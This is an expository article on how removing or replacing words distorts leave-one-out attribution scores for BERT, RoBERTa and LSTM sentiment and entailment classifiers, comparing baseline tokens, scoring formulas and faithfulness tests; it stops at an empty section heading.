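# Out-of-distribution artefacts in removal-based explanations of sentiment and entailment classifiers

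## Explaining a text classifier by removing words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which give predictions without reasons. One common way to look for the reasons is to remove a word from the text, run the classifier again and measure how much the prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the word presumably mattered. These removal-based methods are also called perturbation-based, occlusion or erasure methods. They give each word an attribution score, which represents how much the word contributed to the prediction on that one text.

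Removing a word may make a text out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data. Some of the change in the classifier's output may then come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of the word. Most of the direct evidence on this problem dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa networks. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. BERT processes all the words together and is pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

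### The two tasks

Sentiment classifiers decide whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. They are usually tested on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. For example, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" is labelled negative.

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a street corner". The hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The man is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The man is a professional musician" could be true or false (neutral). Two datasets of such pairs appear often in the literature. Samuel Bowman and three colleagues published SNLI in 2015, and MNLI has about 400,000 pairs from several genres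 of writing.

The classifiers under study differ considerably in accuracy. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier on SST-2, which reached 78% and 86% accuracy, and another LSTM on SNLI, which reached only 63%. Random guessing among SNLI's three classes would give about 33%. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) used stronger RoBERTa models, with 94.5% accuracy on SST-2 and 90.2% on MNLI. Because the SNLI LSTM errs on more than a third of its inputs, even an accurate explanation of it should look odd in places.

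### From words to class probabilities

Before a network can process a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and fragments of rarer words. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens. Each token has a number in the vocabulary and an embedding, which is a vector of numbers that the network looks up and computes with. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Harbecke (2021) points out in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that, because the vocabulary is finite, real texts occupy only isolated points in the space of all possible vectors. The vectors between these points correspond to no text.

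The network's last layer produces one number per class, scaled so that the numbers are positive and add up to 1. These are the class probabilities. A sentiment classifier might give 0.98 for positive and 0.02 for negative.

BERT and RoBERTa are trained in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words around them. BERT's developers hid about 15% of the words. A network trained this way is called a masked language model. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the network is trained further on labelled examples of one task, such as the SST-2 sentences, to make it a classifier.

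A classifier's vocabulary includes special tokens as well as words. [PAD] fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. [UNK] stands for anything the tokenizer cannot represent. [MASK] marks the hidden positions in pre-training. Kim and colleagues ruled it out as a filler for removed words because it does not normally occur in fine-tuning. All three tokens are obvious choices for marking the gap left by a removed word, but each may have appeared often, rarely or never in that position in the classifier's training data.

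### Leave-one-out

The simplest removal-based method removes one token at a time and is therefore known as leave-one-out. Let $x$ be the text, $x_{\setminus i}$ the text without its $i$-th token, and $f_c$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. Harbecke and Alt take the score of the token to be the plain difference in probability:

$$r_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the token supported the class and negative if it counted against the class.

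Kim and colleagues use log-odds instead. The odds of a class with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the score, under the older name "weight of evidence", is the difference between two logarithms:

$$\mathrm{WoE}_i = \log_2 \frac{f_c(x)}{1-f_c(x)} - \log_2 \frac{f_c(x_{\setminus i})}{1-f_c(x_{\setminus i})}$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit, so a token that doubles the odds of its class has a score of one bit.

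Removing a word can change the probability by the same amount in two sentences but change the log-odds by very different amounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier gives "A funny, tender film" a probability of 0.99 for positive, and 0.89 without "funny". It gives "A slow film, funny in places" 0.60, and 0.50 without "funny". The probability falls by 0.10 in both cases. In log-odds, the first score falls from 6.63 bits to 3.02, a loss of 3.61 bits, while the second falls from 0.58 to 0, a loss of 0.58. The loss in log-odds is about six times as large for the first sentence, where the classifier starts near certainty, because the probability of the other class rises elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11. In the second sentence it rises only from 0.40 to 0.50.

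The choice of formula hardly affects how tokens rank within a single text. The prediction on the full text is the same for every token, so both formulas rank tokens by the probability left after removal, with the lowest first. The choice matters for averages over many texts, where a few very confident predictions can dominate a mean in bits.

With three classes, probability differences and log-odds scores also differ in whether they sum to zero across the classes. Say that removing one word from a hypothesis moves entailment from 0.80 to 0.50, neutral from 0.15 to 0.40 and contradiction from 0.05 to 0.10. The word's probability differences for the three classes are 0.30, −0.25 and −0.05, which sum to zero. Harbecke and Alt propose this property as a requirement on any explanation method, the "class zero-sum axiom". The log-odds scores in the same example are about 2.0, −1.9 and −1.1 bits,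 which sum to roughly −1. With two classes, as in SST-2, the log-odds scores also sum to zero.

Both forms can give low scores to important words because they remove tokens one at a time. In "a brilliant, superb film", either adjective may be enough for a positive prediction, so removing only one changes the output little. Both adjectives can then get small scores even though together they determine the prediction.

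### What stands in the gap

Harbecke and Alt note that the term $f_c(x_{\setminus i})$ in the formulas has no exact definition, because the classifier is a function of complete inputs and $x_{\setminus i}$ is incomplete. For example, a network that expects a patient's age, weight and blood pressure cannot run on only two of them. The problem is less obvious with text, because the network can still run on a sentence with a word deleted. But the shortened sentence is another complete input, with its own grammar and its own probability. Deleting the word is therefore one of several conventions for what "without the word" should mean. Others include replacing it with [PAD], [UNK] or a different word.

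Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, define this step precisely. An explanation method needs a function $F(x, S)$ that takes an input $x$ and the set $S$ of features it may use. $F$ must give the same result for any two inputs that agree on all features in $S$, so that the removed values have no influence, and it must agree with the original model when $S$ contains every feature. Any fixed replacement for the removed values satisfies these conditions, even if the completed input does not resemble real data.

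Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods fit this scheme and that three choices are enough to specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it observes, and how it summarises the results into an explanation.

| Method | What takes the place of a removed feature | Behaviour observed | How the method scores a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Removes it alone |
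| PredDiff | Values weighted by their probability given the surroundings | One prediction | Removes it alone |
| LIME (for images) | Fixed default values, such as grey pixels | One prediction | Fits a simple additive model to many removals |
| KernelSHAP | Values drawn from the data, whatever the remaining features are | One prediction | Computes its Shapley value |
| Feature ablation | Nothing; a separate model trains without the feature | Error over a whole dataset | Removes it alone |

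The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the input. It handles the problem with "brilliant" and "superb" by also considering inputs that lack both words, but this makes it depend on how the classifier behaves on inputs with many words removed.

Leave-one-out with a fixed filler, or baseline token, belongs in the first row. The most similar method is PredDiff, which researchers developed for images. It differs only in the second column, the replacement. Because the two methods share the same observed behaviour and scoring rule, any disagreement between them must come from the replacement. The averaging methods for text that appeared in 2020 apply the idea of PredDiff to words.

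### From general classifiers to text

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed leave-one-out in 2008, before the networks to which researchers now apply it existed. They used it to explain single predictions of any classifier by comparing its output with and without a given feature. Harbecke and Alt credit them with the probability difference, while Kim and colleagues credit them with the weight of evidence. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied the same operation to image classifiers by covering parts of a picture, which is where the term "occlusion" comes from.

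Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to neural networks for language. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, units inside the network and whole words, and trained a separate system to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change a decision. At the word level, they compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes from very negative to very positive.

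Their score, unlike the two above, is the change in the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, divided by that logarithm's original value. The negative logarithm is near zero when the network is confident and right. The formula as printed gives a negative number when erasure harms the prediction, but the published tables give a positive one. In the bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104, which a fall in probability from 0.99 to about 0.35 would produce. This measure exaggerates changes near certainty even more than log-odds do. The two invented drops of 0.10 above would score about 10.6 and 0.36, a ratio of thirty to one. The very large scores at the top of the list are therefore partly a product of the scale.

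The words with negative scores, whose removal improved the prediction, are perhaps more instructive. In the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", erasing "skip" improved the prediction because the network had evidently treated the word as unfavourable. Li and colleagues recommended the method for finding such errors.

They defined erasing a vector dimension as setting its value to zero, and Kim and colleagues describe the erasure of words in the same way. For words, though, "zero" can mean either a vector of zeros or token number zero. In BERT's vocabulary, token number zero is [PAD]. The network looks up an embedding for it as for any other token, and that embedding need not be a vector of zeros. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, "zero erasure" means using the [PAD] token. According to them, several papers from 2018 and 2019 used a similar scheme, and nobody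 in language processing had yet objected that the erased input, the text on which the classifier runs a second time, might mislead.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The list that Li and colleagues obtained, with "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" at the top, looks right, but it is harder to establish that it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many earlier authors had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and it can have either quality without the other.

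Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate that the prediction was correct. But the highlights would be unrelated to the classifier's reasoning, so an explanation's usefulness to people is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert approval is not evidence of faithfulness either, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

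When an explanation gives a high score to a comma or a function word, the classifier may really have relied on it, though readers tend to blame the explanation method. Harbecke points out that neural networks pick up statistical regularities that people overlook, and that explanations are most useful when a model relies on some accident of the data. If a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director tend to be negative, a faithful explanation should highlight the director's name, even though no human annotator would mark it as an expression of sentiment. Similarly, the correct explanation of a wrong prediction may highlight words that an expert would never choose.

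So there is no ground truth for checking an explanation. Human annotations record what people find important, and what the classifier relied on can only be learned from the classifier itself, whose workings are what we are trying to explain. Harbecke adds that any explanation simplifies the model, so more than one sensible explanation of the same prediction probably exists. He doubts that a general test of explanation methods is possible and suggests formal requirements, such as the zero-sum axiom, as a partial substitute. These requirements give only limited help in choosing a replacement for a removed word. One of them, Sensitivity-1, requires a word's score to equal the change in prediction when the word is removed, but this is the same as the leave-one-out formula and also leaves "removal" undefined.

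Jacovi and Goldberg are less pessimistic about testing. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. One test they survey is erasure, which removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. It has the considerable advantage of needing no human judge, but it assumes that words contribute independently of one another, which is already doubtful for "brilliant" and "superb". Because the test removes words just as the method being tested does, a researcher must again decide what to put in their place. Harbecke considers the distinction between explaining and evaluating largely artificial. His own work supports this view, since he first conceived the explanation method in his thesis as a way to evaluate other people's methods.

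## How a removed word can mislead the explanation

A leave-one-out score combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of adding a gap or filler that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data.

### Splitting the score

With the class left out of the notation, and $x_b$ for the text with the baseline token $b$ in place of the word, the score is $f(x) - f(x_b)$. Now imagine listing every word that could plausibly stand in that position, running the classifier on each completed sentence and averaging the outputs, with each word weighted by its probability in the context. Call this average $m$. Adding and subtracting it leaves the score unchanged:

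$$f(x) - f(x_b) = [f(x) - m] + [m - f(x_b)]$$

The first bracket compares the actual word with its plausible alternatives. All of these inputs are ordinary sentences, so the difference reflects the word. The second bracket is the out-of-distribution artefact. It compares ordinary sentences with the erased input, so it depends on the surrounding words and the filler but not on the removed word.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which a classifier assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma scores 0.089, or about 2.5 bits in log-odds, which is high for a comma. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977 and with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position. If the average over all candidates were 0.975, for example, the comma itself would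 account for 0.004 of the score and the artefact for 0.085.

If the average $m$ were 0.93 instead, the same score would split into 0.049 and 0.040. The sum is fixed, but the split depends on how one estimates $m$, so the size of the artefact is always an estimate. Ideally, the weights in $m$ would be the probabilities of words in texts of the task. Nobody knows these, so Harbecke uses the probabilities of a masked language model instead, and a different language model would give a different $m$. Some of the sentences that a language model completes are grammatical but make no sense for the task, so the average itself can include unfamiliar inputs.

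### Comparing two baselines

Comparing two fillers requires no such estimate. If $b$ and $b'$ are two baseline tokens, the scores of the same word differ by

$$[f(x) - f(x_b)] - [f(x) - f(x_{b'})] = f(x_{b'}) - f(x_b)$$

When two scores for the same word are subtracted, the prediction on the full text cancels out. If replacing the comma with [UNK] gave 0.95, the comma's score would be 0.029 instead of 0.089. The difference of 0.060 equals 0.95 minus 0.89, the predictions on the two erased inputs. The same holds in log-odds, using their log-odds instead of their probabilities.

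Replacing a word with [PAD] or [UNK] removes it from the input in both cases, so the difference between the two resulting scores cannot depend on the original word. In the frame "It 's a … .", switching from [PAD] to [UNK] shifts the positive-class score of "masterpiece" by exactly as much as that of "disaster". The shift varies by position, so changing the filler can alter how the words in a sentence rank as well as their scores. The size of these shifts in practice has to be measured.

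When two baselines give different scores, at least one score must contain an artefact, but the identity is not enough to tell which. Matching scores can also contain artefacts, because both baselines can shift the classifier's output by the same amount in the same direction.

### A classifier that dislikes bad grammar

Harbecke and Alt describe a hypothetical sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It 's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", which the classifier labels negative because it is ungrammatical. But deleting "It", "'s" or "a" also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so all four words get similar, high scores. In a negative review, deleting a word hardly changes the prediction, because the classifier labels the resulting ungrammatical text negative too, so the words get scores near zero.

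To illustrate the two parts of the score with invented numbers, suppose the classifier gives each full sentence a probability of 0.98 for its correct class and every broken sentence 0.97 for negative. Filling the last position with plausible words, such as "classic" and "failure", gives an average of 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative. Replacing "a" with another determiner changes the probabilities very little.

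| Word and sentence | Class explained | Part due to the word | Part due to the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "masterpiece" in "It 's a masterpiece." | Positive | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| "a" in "It 's a masterpiece." | Positive | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| "disaster" in "It 's a disaster." | Negative | 0.53 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| "a" in "It 's a disaster." | Negative | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

"Disaster" matters slightly more to its sentence than "masterpiece" does, but its score is almost zero because the artefact cancels its contribution. A reader would conclude that the classifier did not use the word, although replacing it with "classic" would reverse the prediction.

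Harbecke and Alt's RoBERTa classifier is less simple than the hypothetical one. For the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the largest deletion score is 1, so removing a single word completely reversed the decision. The hypothetical classifier could reverse its decision this way only if the remaining text were still grammatical.

Classifying sentences by grammaticality is a real task that comes closer to the thought experiment. Harbecke fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA, a collection of English sentences that linguists marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and examined sentences that the classifier got right with a probability of at least 0.9. Deletion and [UNK] gave higher scores to words in the 678 acceptable sentences than to words in the 165 unacceptable ones. The thought experiment predicts this difference, because breaking an acceptable sentence changes its class,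 whereas an unacceptable sentence usually stays unacceptable.

Replacements from a language model had the opposite effect. The average word score was 0.275 in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones, because the language model tended to repair bad sentences and keep good ones intact. Harbecke takes this as evidence that the language model approximates the data in this task poorly. He adds that the two classes need not have symmetrical explanations, since there are many more ways to spoil a sentence than to write a good one. Still, the CoLA results show that $m$ can have its own systematic error.

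### Whether the error has a direction

Kim and colleagues expect the artefact to inflate importance scores. They argue that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities to out-of-distribution inputs. The predicted probability for an input with a word erased would then be too low, and unimportant words would seem to matter.

For this tendency they cite Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which reports the probability of the top class on familiar and unfamiliar data. One of the classifiers, trained on amateur film reviews, gave its top class an average probability of only 62% on product reviews and 63% on snippets from professional critics. A randomly chosen familiar review had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one about 95% of the time.

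This is good evidence of a tendency across whole texts from another source, but not across sentences with gaps. The sentiment classifier averaged the vectors of all the words in a review, so it could not detect word order, let alone a gap in the syntax. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found an exception among their image classifiers, a network for handwritten digits that gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They warn that a probability viewed in isolation can be misleading.

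Results on damaged text point the other way. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on inputs that they had made meaningless, for example by sorting the words alphabetically or dropping the half that mattered least. Crowd workers judged between 80% and 100% of the results invalid, depending on the method. The classifiers remained confident all the same:

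| Dataset | Average top probability, original text | Average top probability, damaged text | Same label after dropping half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.75% | 99.13% | 82.5% |
| SNLI | 98.38% | 92.46% | 72.7% |
| MNLI | 98.27% | 94.63% | 69.4% |

Confidence does fall, which weakly supports the tendency Hendrycks and Gimpel reported, but it falls far too little to support a general rule about erased inputs. The classifier usually kept its label, which would make the removed words look irrelevant, but in 17% to 31% of cases it switched to another, which would make them look decisive. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, likewise found confident predictions on SNLI hypotheses cut down to one or two words. Both experiments count against the general rule, but they damage the text much more than leave-one-out does,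 so they don't show how often removing a single word has either effect.

Part of Kim and colleagues' prediction does hold, though for a different reason. If the classifier is nearly certain of a class and remains so under the plausible replacements, as with the comma, then $m$ is close to 1. Since $f(x_b)$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, $m - f(x_b)$ cannot fall much below zero. The artefact can raise the score considerably but can hardly lower it. Unimportant words in confident predictions are therefore much more likely to be scored too high than too low, however networks generally behave on strange inputs.

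This argument works for probability differences but not for log-odds, which have no upper limit and which Kim and colleagues use. If erasing the comma had raised the probability from 0.979 to 0.999, the comma would have scored −0.02 as a probability difference but about −4.4 bits in log-odds. The argument also fails for important words. When $m$ is 0.55, as for "masterpiece", the artefact can be anywhere between −0.45 and 0.55.

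Predicting whether an important word's score will be too high or too low requires measuring how removing words shifts a particular classifier's predictions. If removal shifts them towards negative, scores will be inflated for inputs originally classified as positive and deflated for those classified as negative. This is an example of missingness bias, a systematic shift towards some classes caused by removal itself.

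### Distribution shift and lost information

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used image classifiers to give an influential account of what is wrong with an explanation that contains this artefact. They argued that when performance drops after removal, the cause may be either the lost information or the shift in the input distribution, and that nobody can tell which without retraining the network. In their view, a filler is uninformative only if the network has learned in training to treat it that way.

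Hooker et al. (2019) replaced a random 90% of each image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on the intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, so missing information cannot be the main cause of the fall to 0.5%. For this reason, their test, ROAR, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network and measures the lost accuracy.

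However, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is not the one whose predictions needed explaining. It may have learned to use remaining information that the old network ignored. The difference between 76.68 and 63.53 therefore does not measure how much information the old network lost.

Hooker and colleagues tested feature removal on artificial data. Each example had 16 features. All contained a multiple of the same random noise, and only four also contained the signal that determined the label. The researchers removed the other twelve first. The existing linear model's accuracy fell quickly, whereas retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. A least-squares model gives weight to the noise-only features because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. The existing model therefore did depend on them, although Hooker and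 colleagues interpreted its drop in accuracy as misleading. Retraining showed which features the task requires, but not which ones this model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later found another weakness in the remedy, which they describe in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered finished explanations of image classifiers without using the model or the data. These changes could not add information about the model, but they often improved the ROAR score, apparently because the test favours blurry explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still repeats the original argument and counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness.

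Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the argument for a single trained model. They see "no ambiguity" about why its confidence dropped, because replacing the features changed the prediction. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

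The difference $f(x) - f(x_b)$ is the exact effect of replacing the word with the filler. Most readers, though, take this score to describe the word alone, when it also includes the effect of the strange input that the replacement creates. Separating the two effects does not always require another model, because $m$ is an average of the same trained classifier's outputs on sentences that resemble its training data. With a good estimate of $m$, one can calculate how much of the drop came from the strange input, and the result will be as reliable as that estimate.

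### What the training data never settled

Hase and colleagues nevertheless think that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem, because they make explanations socially misaligned. An explanation is socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an attribution score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence. But a network's output also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies its design gives it before it learns from data. Training limits these influences on familiar inputs, but they can have more effect on the output, and therefore on the score, when an input is unlike anything the model was trained on.

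One example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words. Replacing the word with [MASK] turns every input into a lone [MASK] token, so every explanation depends on $f(\text{[MASK]})$, which no training example corrected. Suppose one seed gives [MASK] a positive probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.20, while both networks classify "brilliant" and "dreadful" correctly with probability 0.98. A word's score is how far the probability of its class falls when the word is masked. With the first seed, "brilliant" scores 0.28 for positive and "dreadful" scores 0.68 for negative. With the second, "brilliant" scores 0.78 and "dreadful" 0.18. Negative words therefore look more than twice as important as positive ones in the first network and less than a quarter as important in the second.

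The example is deliberately extreme. In a full sentence, the remaining words constrain the output. The data have some effect even on the output for the lone [MASK], because fine-tuning changes weights that the network also uses to process that token. Hase and colleagues also concede that seeds affect predictions on familiar inputs. The difference they identified is therefore one of degree, and its size has to be measured.

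Experiments by Hase and colleagues give indirect support. They trained BERT on SNLI in the usual way and searched at random for small sets of words that would preserve its prediction. On average, these sets left the classifier slightly more confident than the full text did. When they included inputs with randomly removed words in the training, the best sets from the same search lowered its confidence by about 15 percentage points. Training on inputs with missing words evidently changes the results a great deal. But the comparison is between two differently trained models, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed, and Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their training removes the influence of seed and prior. Their account of what people expect from a score is also a suggestion, not a finding about readers.

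Social misalignment also applies to fewer cases than the confounding argument. Suppose people who dislike a film write sloppier reviews, and every network trained on these reviews learns to treat bad grammar as a sign of a negative review, whatever its random seed. The response to a broken sentence would then come from the data, as Hase and colleagues require. Yet "a" would still score as high as "masterpiece", because deleting either word breaks the sentence. Hooker and colleagues' objection still applies, because the score for "a" combines the effect of losing the article with the effect of breaking the grammar.

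## How the explanation changes with the replacement

Removing tokens disturbs a classifier more or less depending on what replaces them. Researchers have used six fixed replacements with BERT and RoBERTa, which are both transformers. A transformer adds a position vector to each token's embedding and passes the sums through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights, known as attention, add up to 1.

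| Replacement | What the classifier receives at the gap | Where BERT or RoBERTa met this in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; later words move up one place | Only as ordinary shorter texts |
| Attention masking | A token that all other positions ignore | At the end of short texts |
| [MASK] | The embedding of [MASK] | At hidden positions in pre-training |
| [UNK] | The embedding of [UNK] | Rarely in BERT, almost never in RoBERTa |
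| [PAD] | The embedding of [PAD] | At the end of short texts, where other positions ignore it |
| Zero vector | A position without a word | Nowhere |

### What each replacement does

Deleting a word moves all later words to earlier positions. If one deletes "a" from "It 's a masterpiece .", "masterpiece" moves from fourth to third position and the full stop from fifth to fourth. BERT adds a separate learned vector for each position, so every later word receives a different position vector. Deleting an early word shifts more of the text than deleting a late one, and some of the change in the prediction may come from this shift. ModernBERT, a successor from 2024, encodes the distances between tokens instead, so deletion changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of the deleted word.

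Position can influence an explanation even when it carries no information. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The highest-scored token still fell at some positions more often than others, and in BERT these were mostly towards the end. Kamp and colleagues compared whole explanation methods and did not isolate the effect of shifting words, but their result is a reason to keep positions fixed.

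Hase and colleagues introduced attention masking, which multiplies the removed token's attention weights by zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again, as the supplement to their paper describes. If a position gives three tokens the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, removing the first token changes the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The remaining words keep their positions, so the removal still leaves a gap in the numbering, such as a jump from position 3 to position 5. Unlike deletion and the special tokens, which only change the text, attention masking requires access to the inside of the network.

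Pre-training hides words behind [MASK], not [UNK], so only the embedding of [MASK] is trained to mark a gap. Harbecke nevertheless considers [UNK] better suited than deletion to classifiers that began as masked language models, though the reason is not obvious. RoBERTa's tokenizer can build any string from single bytes, so its training texts contain practically no unknown tokens, and the network has had almost no opportunity to learn what [UNK] means.

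[PAD] is common in training, but the software normally masks it from attention. If it replaces a word in the middle of a sentence without that mask, the network has to process an embedding that other positions did not attend to during training. With the mask, the replacement amounts to attention masking. Accounts of the embedding conflict. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) describes it as an untrained vector of zeros, which could by accident lie close to some word with a definite meaning. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) suggests that pre-training or fine-tuning may have changed it. Either description can be right, depending on the model and software.

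The zero vector replaces the removed word's embedding. BERT still adds the position vector and rescales the sum, so the layers above receive a vector of normal size that belongs to no word, even though zeroing the embedding seems equivalent to blacking out a pixel. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) named the zero vector as the probable reason one gradient-based method had produced no recognisable pattern, and called the choice of a better baseline an open problem.

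An all-zero input need not be neutral either. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) explained a transformer that classifies DNA sequences, using a mask that shrinks its embeddings towards zero. They expected a blank input to give all classes about the same probability, but it did not. The network averages its output over all positions before it classifies, and every blank position still contributed something, so they had to apply the mask again just before the averaging. They say that classifiers that read the result from a single special token do not need this correction. Their evidence comes from DNA, but text classifiers can also average over positions.

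### Two meanings of "zero"

Kim and colleagues' "zero erasure" uses [PAD], whereas Hase and colleagues' "zero vector" sets the embedding itself to zero. A bad result for one is therefore not evidence against the other. Attributions are also inconsistent, as Harbecke credits Li and colleagues with introducing deletion to language processing, while Kim and colleagues credit the same paper with replacing words by zero.

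Explanation methods in a comparison may also differ in the replacements they use. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) applied three methods to BERT classifiers. It used [MASK] for leave-one-out, deletion for LIME and the zero vector for integrated gradients, which adds up the network's responses along a path from a baseline to the real text. If the methods score a word differently, the cause may be the scoring rule, the replacement or both.

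### Deletion, [UNK] and likely words

Harbecke and Alt compared deletion and [UNK] with replacements from a language model, BERT, which they used to estimate the average $m$ over plausible words. The classifiers were a large RoBERTa for MNLI and smaller ones for SST-2 and CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They scored every word in the development sets for the correct class. They computed the Pearson correlation between two methods' scores within each text, then averaged the correlations over all texts.

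On MNLI, the language model's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with those from deletion and 0.58 with those from [UNK]. On SST-2, the figures were 0.52 and 0.47, and on CoLA only 0.25 and 0.21. A correlation of 0.60 within a text means that one set of scores accounts for 36% of the variance in the other. Pearson correlation ignores differences in overall level and scale, so the fillers must have changed how the words' scores compare with one another. The low values on CoLA are unsurprising, since the classifier predicts whether a sentence is grammatical and a filler can break the grammar.

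These figures show that the explanations differ, but not which is more faithful. They also leave open how far deletion and [UNK] agree with each other, because Harbecke and Alt do not report that correlation. It cannot be worked out from the other two. If the language model's scores correlate at $r_1$ with deletion and at $r_2$ with [UNK] in a given text, the missing correlation can lie anywhere in the range

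$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With 0.60 and 0.58, this range runs from about −0.30 to almost 1.

For the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the largest word score is 1 under deletion, 0.35 under [UNK] and 0.76 under the language model. The word that scores 1 under deletion can therefore score at most 0.35 under [UNK], so the predictions on the two erased inputs must differ by at least 0.65. Deleting this word reverses the classification, while replacing it with [UNK] only weakens the classification.

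"Forced" has a high score only when the language model supplies the replacement. Harbecke and Alt drew 100 words for this position. Sixteen words came up more than once, and together they account for 43 of the draws:

| Word in place of "forced" | Times drawn | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
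| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| real | 2 | 0.0065 |
| low, old, quiet, yes | 2 each | 1 |
| beautiful, nice, perfect, sweet, wonderful | 2 each | Below 0.001 |

Weighted by how often each of these words was drawn, the average probability of negative is about 0.55. The full text has a probability near 1, so using only these words as replacements would give "forced" a score of about 0.45. The classifier switched to positive in 19 of the 43 draws. For instance, it gave "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" a probability near 1 of being positive.

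Deletion and [UNK] give "forced" a low score because the remaining words are enough for a negative prediction. The language model gives it a high score because many of the words that could have appeared there would have reversed the prediction. Both results are true of this classifier, but deletion and [UNK] test whether the prediction needs the word, while the language model tests whether it depends on this word rather than another. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which was tested. Some of the language model's suggestions are also unnatural. The most frequent one repeats the next adjective and produces "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending".

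### [PAD] against [UNK] and [MASK]

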